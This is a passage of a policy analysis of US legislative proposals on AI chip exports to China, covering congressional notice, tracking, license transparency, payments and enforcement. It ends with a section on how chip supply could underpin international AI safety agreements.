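The arms-sale law lets any senator force a vote on a resolution to block a sale, but Mast's June text has no such procedure, so Senate leaders could ignore a resolution until the 30 days ran out. If the President took the full ten days allowed for a veto, not counting Sundays, Congress would have less than three weeks to pass the resolution and override the veto. In 1986 the override vote came 15 days after the veto. The bill allows 60 days for notices sent between July 10 and September 7, when Congress takes its summer break.

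It is stricter in another respect, because it has no emergency exception like the one the administration used in 2019.

Advance notice to Congress would probably have made some difference to the H200 licenses. BIS approved 21 applications in about five months, few enough for committee staff to read. With notice, BIS would have had to defend sales to Tencent before approving them. Instead, the sales became public half a year later. But Congress would have needed a two-thirds vote in both houses to stop a sale that the President had personally announced.

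### Supply, tracking and remote access

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting. Senator Jim Banks offered it with Senator Elizabeth Warren as an amendment in September 2025 (Congressional Record, 2025). The Senate passed its defense bill with the amendment included by 77 votes to 20 (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). Nvidia lobbied against the amendment with White House backing, and negotiators removed it from the final law.

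Under the Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act, the Commerce Department would have to certify that exports won't undermine American supply or divert factory capacity, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). This requirement would protect American buyers during a shortage, but it would do little to deny China chips during a glut, as in the summer of 2026, when Nvidia had more H200s than it could sell.

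The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. Commerce would have to make companies track where their exported chips are or keep checking the stock, according to Faisal. Better detection helps only if officials act on it. In the earlier example, a smuggler stops when the chance of punishment reaches one in six, or about 17%. If tracking caught 90% of diverted shipments but only one case in seven led to charges, the chance would be

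0.9 × 1/7 ≈ 13%

which is still too low. Tracking would leave better evidence, though, and might persuade prosecutors to take more cases. It could also give Beijing another reason to reject licensed chips, since Chinese regulators have already accused Nvidia of building in tracking features.

Without waiting for the law, Nvidia said on November 30 that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track chips for government audits.

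The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from allied companies such as the Netherlands' ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give their governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators softened the servicing ban so that companies could still apply for American permission. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Netherlands has a lot to lose. A statutory ban on Blackwell sales would help Washington persuade the Dutch by showing that the law required American companies to give up business too, but an 18-month limit on the ban makes it less persuasive.

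BIS has moved faster than Congress on remote access. It issued its November rule four days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around him. The defense package has its own remote-access language, which Senator Dave McCormick supports. The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, a separate bill that would give BIS clear authority over the use of chips through a network. A statute would make the November rule harder for a later administration to reverse or a company to challenge in court.

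Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Warren said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing that she would fight for "aggressive action" on AI in the coming Congress (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, has proposed banning H200 sales outright. The new majorities could therefore pass stricter bills than the current ones, but they would still need Trump's signature or many Republican votes to enact them.

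### Publishing licensing decisions

ECRA already requires BIS to give licensing information to a congressional committee with jurisdiction when its chair or senior minority member asks. The committee can publish confidential information only if the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. Mast used ECRA to release the chip figures in November 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the law's history.

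Publishing license data lets outsiders check what officials told them. Allies can see which Chinese companies Washington trusts, and researchers can see how often BIS refuses licenses. But the November figures were already six months old, and a committee whose majority supports the President might never publish any figures. The data also doesn't show why BIS approved a sale, so outsiders can't use it to tell whether BIS did so in return for a payment.

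Regular reports on licensing would be more useful than occasional revelations. BIS could report every quarter how many chips of each type companies had asked to export, been licensed to export and shipped. It could name the buyers a year later to protect commercial secrets. These reports might sometimes weaken the controls' reputation, since an ally that learned how many exceptions Washington grants might want its own. But allies will probably find out eventually, and they may trust Washington less if they learn about the exceptions from a scandal.

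Published criteria help most when outsiders can check them. Anyone with the data sheet can tell whether a chip has a TPP below 21,000, but people outside the government can't easily tell whether a sale will "adversely impact" national security. The cap on exports at half of American volume falls in between, because the limit is clear but checking it requires sales figures that Nvidia doesn't publish by chip. BIS could make the cap checkable by publishing the running totals.

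### Payments and the people who enforce the rules

A law against payments would have to cover more than license fees, which ECRA already forbids, because the government now collects its 25% as an import tariff. Customs law often refunds duties on imported goods that a company later exports, but presidents have denied that refund for other national security tariffs, such as those on steel. Congress could require the refund for licensed chips. In the earlier example of a $30,000 chip, the government would then get $4,725 in tax whether the buyer was American or Chinese, so it would have no financial reason to prefer the Chinese buyer.

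Congress would also have to decide how broad to make the ban. A ban on money, shares or investment from the applicant would stop revenue deals but still let Washington relax a control in exchange for magnets. A broader ban on every concession unrelated to security would stop both. Under either ban, sales that officials want for other reasons would still go ahead, but without the payment.

Enforcement is hard to separate from trade negotiations. The Commerce Secretary promotes American exports as well as overseeing BIS, so moving BIS's agents to another department might protect them. But moving them to the Treasury would put them under another negotiator. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed Commerce to act against Megaspeed, but he also announced the suspension of the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade truce. China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy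 Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) mentions reported differences between Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip exports, so the result might also depend on who held each job.

Rules that protect individual enforcement cases would be more promising. Congress could require senior officials to record their contacts with investigators. It could also give BIS a deadline for deciding whether to list a company after an inspection raises serious doubts. BIS could still decide against listing, but it would have to tell the committees why. A six-month deadline would have forced a decision on Megaspeed by the end of 2025.

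Congress can also use its existing powers more aggressively. The Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he misses his December 17 hearing, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

More staff would help under any of these rules. The bipartisan BIS STRENGTH Act would let the agency hire 25 technical experts at higher pay, within existing federal limits. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* reported that BIS was due to receive $235 million in a spending package. Customs had assessed about four times that amount in tariffs on advanced chips by early November 2026.

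### The price of rigidity

Any threshold written into law will eventually be out of date. The June text would bar BIS from changing its thresholds until 24 months after the AI strategy is delivered, and would then require a majority vote of an interagency committee. If the strategy took six months, the thresholds would stay fixed for two and a half years, and Chinese chips might pass some of them in that time. BIS could probably still add stricter controls under its general ECRA powers, so the freeze would mainly prevent loosening. Limiting discretion this way is sensible because the worry is about officials selling exceptions, not closing loopholes.

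An automatic formula could keep a threshold current, but its effect would depend on the benchmark. If the law let China buy chips with up to 30% of the TPP of the best American chip, the B300's TPP of 56,000 would put the limit at 16,800, and the H200 would qualify. If the next flagship doubled that performance, the limit would rise to 33,600 and admit the B30A, even if Chinese chips hadn't improved at all. A limit tied to the best chip that China can make in quantity would rise only as Chinese chips improved and the control lost its value, but officials would have to estimate Chinese output, which they have found difficult.

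A rigid control is also harder to lift in exchange for a concession, so it can be a weaker bargaining tool even if it denies chips more reliably. In the earlier formula, a target should concede if doing so would harm it by less than h(p + a − 1), where h is the harm from the control, p is the probability that the control stays if the target refuses, and a is the probability that Washington lifts it if the target concedes. If h is 10, a flexible control with p at 60% and a at 80% could win a concession that harms the target by up to 4. A law might raise p to 100% but cut a to 20%, because Congress would have to agree to lift the control, and the limit would fall to 2.

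The White House's most serious objection is that the bill would limit Trump's ability to bargain with China. In January 2026 David Sacks, then the President's adviser on AI, endorsed a post that said the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China." But the bill covers only AI chips, so Washington could still have traded chip-design software for magnets, its most defensible bargain with Beijing. Mast and Banks present the bill as support for Trump's own refusal to sell Blackwell chips, and it would constrain him little if he intends to keep refusing.

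Other critics have more practical concerns. Darrell Issa, the Republican who voted present, told the committee that "Congress is not a good regulator." He wanted the review at the start of an application so it wouldn't delay production. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued for keeping the defense bill "clean" to avoid harming the chip industry.

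A law doesn't guarantee that officials will carry it out, either. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then put off enforcing it for a year while he negotiated a sale. Companies and foreign governments that remember this will trust a chip law somewhat less, even if it passes by large majorities.

### What an AI safety agreement would need from a chip supplier

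Some proposals would use chip supply for more than slowing China. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) suggests that the United States and its allies share the benefits of AI with countries that regulate it for safety, and use their control of chips to keep others from undermining the arrangement. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how inspectors could check whether a country was following an agreed limit on training large models. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model being trained, and inspectors would compare those copies with the developer's records.

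Safety conditions on supply require the buyer to believe that chips will keep coming if it complies. Suppose the conditions cost a country 20 at the start, and the chips are worth 10 a year for five years. If it puts the chance that supply continues at 90% each year, it expects

10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) ≈ 37

and should accept. At 60% a year it expects only about 14 and should refuse. A supplier that cuts off chips during a tariff dispute lowers these odds for every later agreement. So does one that sells to a buyer that broke the safety terms but offered enough money. The June version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would make Washington more predictable in refusing chips, but by canceling existing licenses it would also remind buyers that a license may not last.

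Verification depends more on enforcement than on promises. Under Shavit's scheme, inspectors need to know where nearly all the advanced chips are, because a country could train a forbidden model on chips it had never declared. Epoch AI's high estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is more than five times its low estimate, so an agreement that relied on chip counts would need a much better record of past sales.

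A stronger proposal is James Petrie's "offline licensing," in which a chip stops working after a set amount of use unless its owner gets a new license. This would let a supplier enforce an agreement on chips it had already delivered, which is otherwise one of the hardest problems. It would also require extraordinary trust from buyers. Few governments would run their hospitals or armies on chips that the US government could let expire during an unrelated trade dispute. They might accept this if several countries had to agree before withholding a license.

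Nuclear fuel suppliers have faced the same problem. In 1974 the United States stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium, and in 1978 Congress imposed new conditions on existing nuclear cooperation agreements. Both moves gave European countries and Japan further reason to build their own enrichment plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency later set up a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that follow its safeguards but lose their normal supply. Uranium keeps for decades, but a stockpile of AI chips would be outdated within a few years. A similar guarantee for chips would therefore have to be a right to buy from new production.
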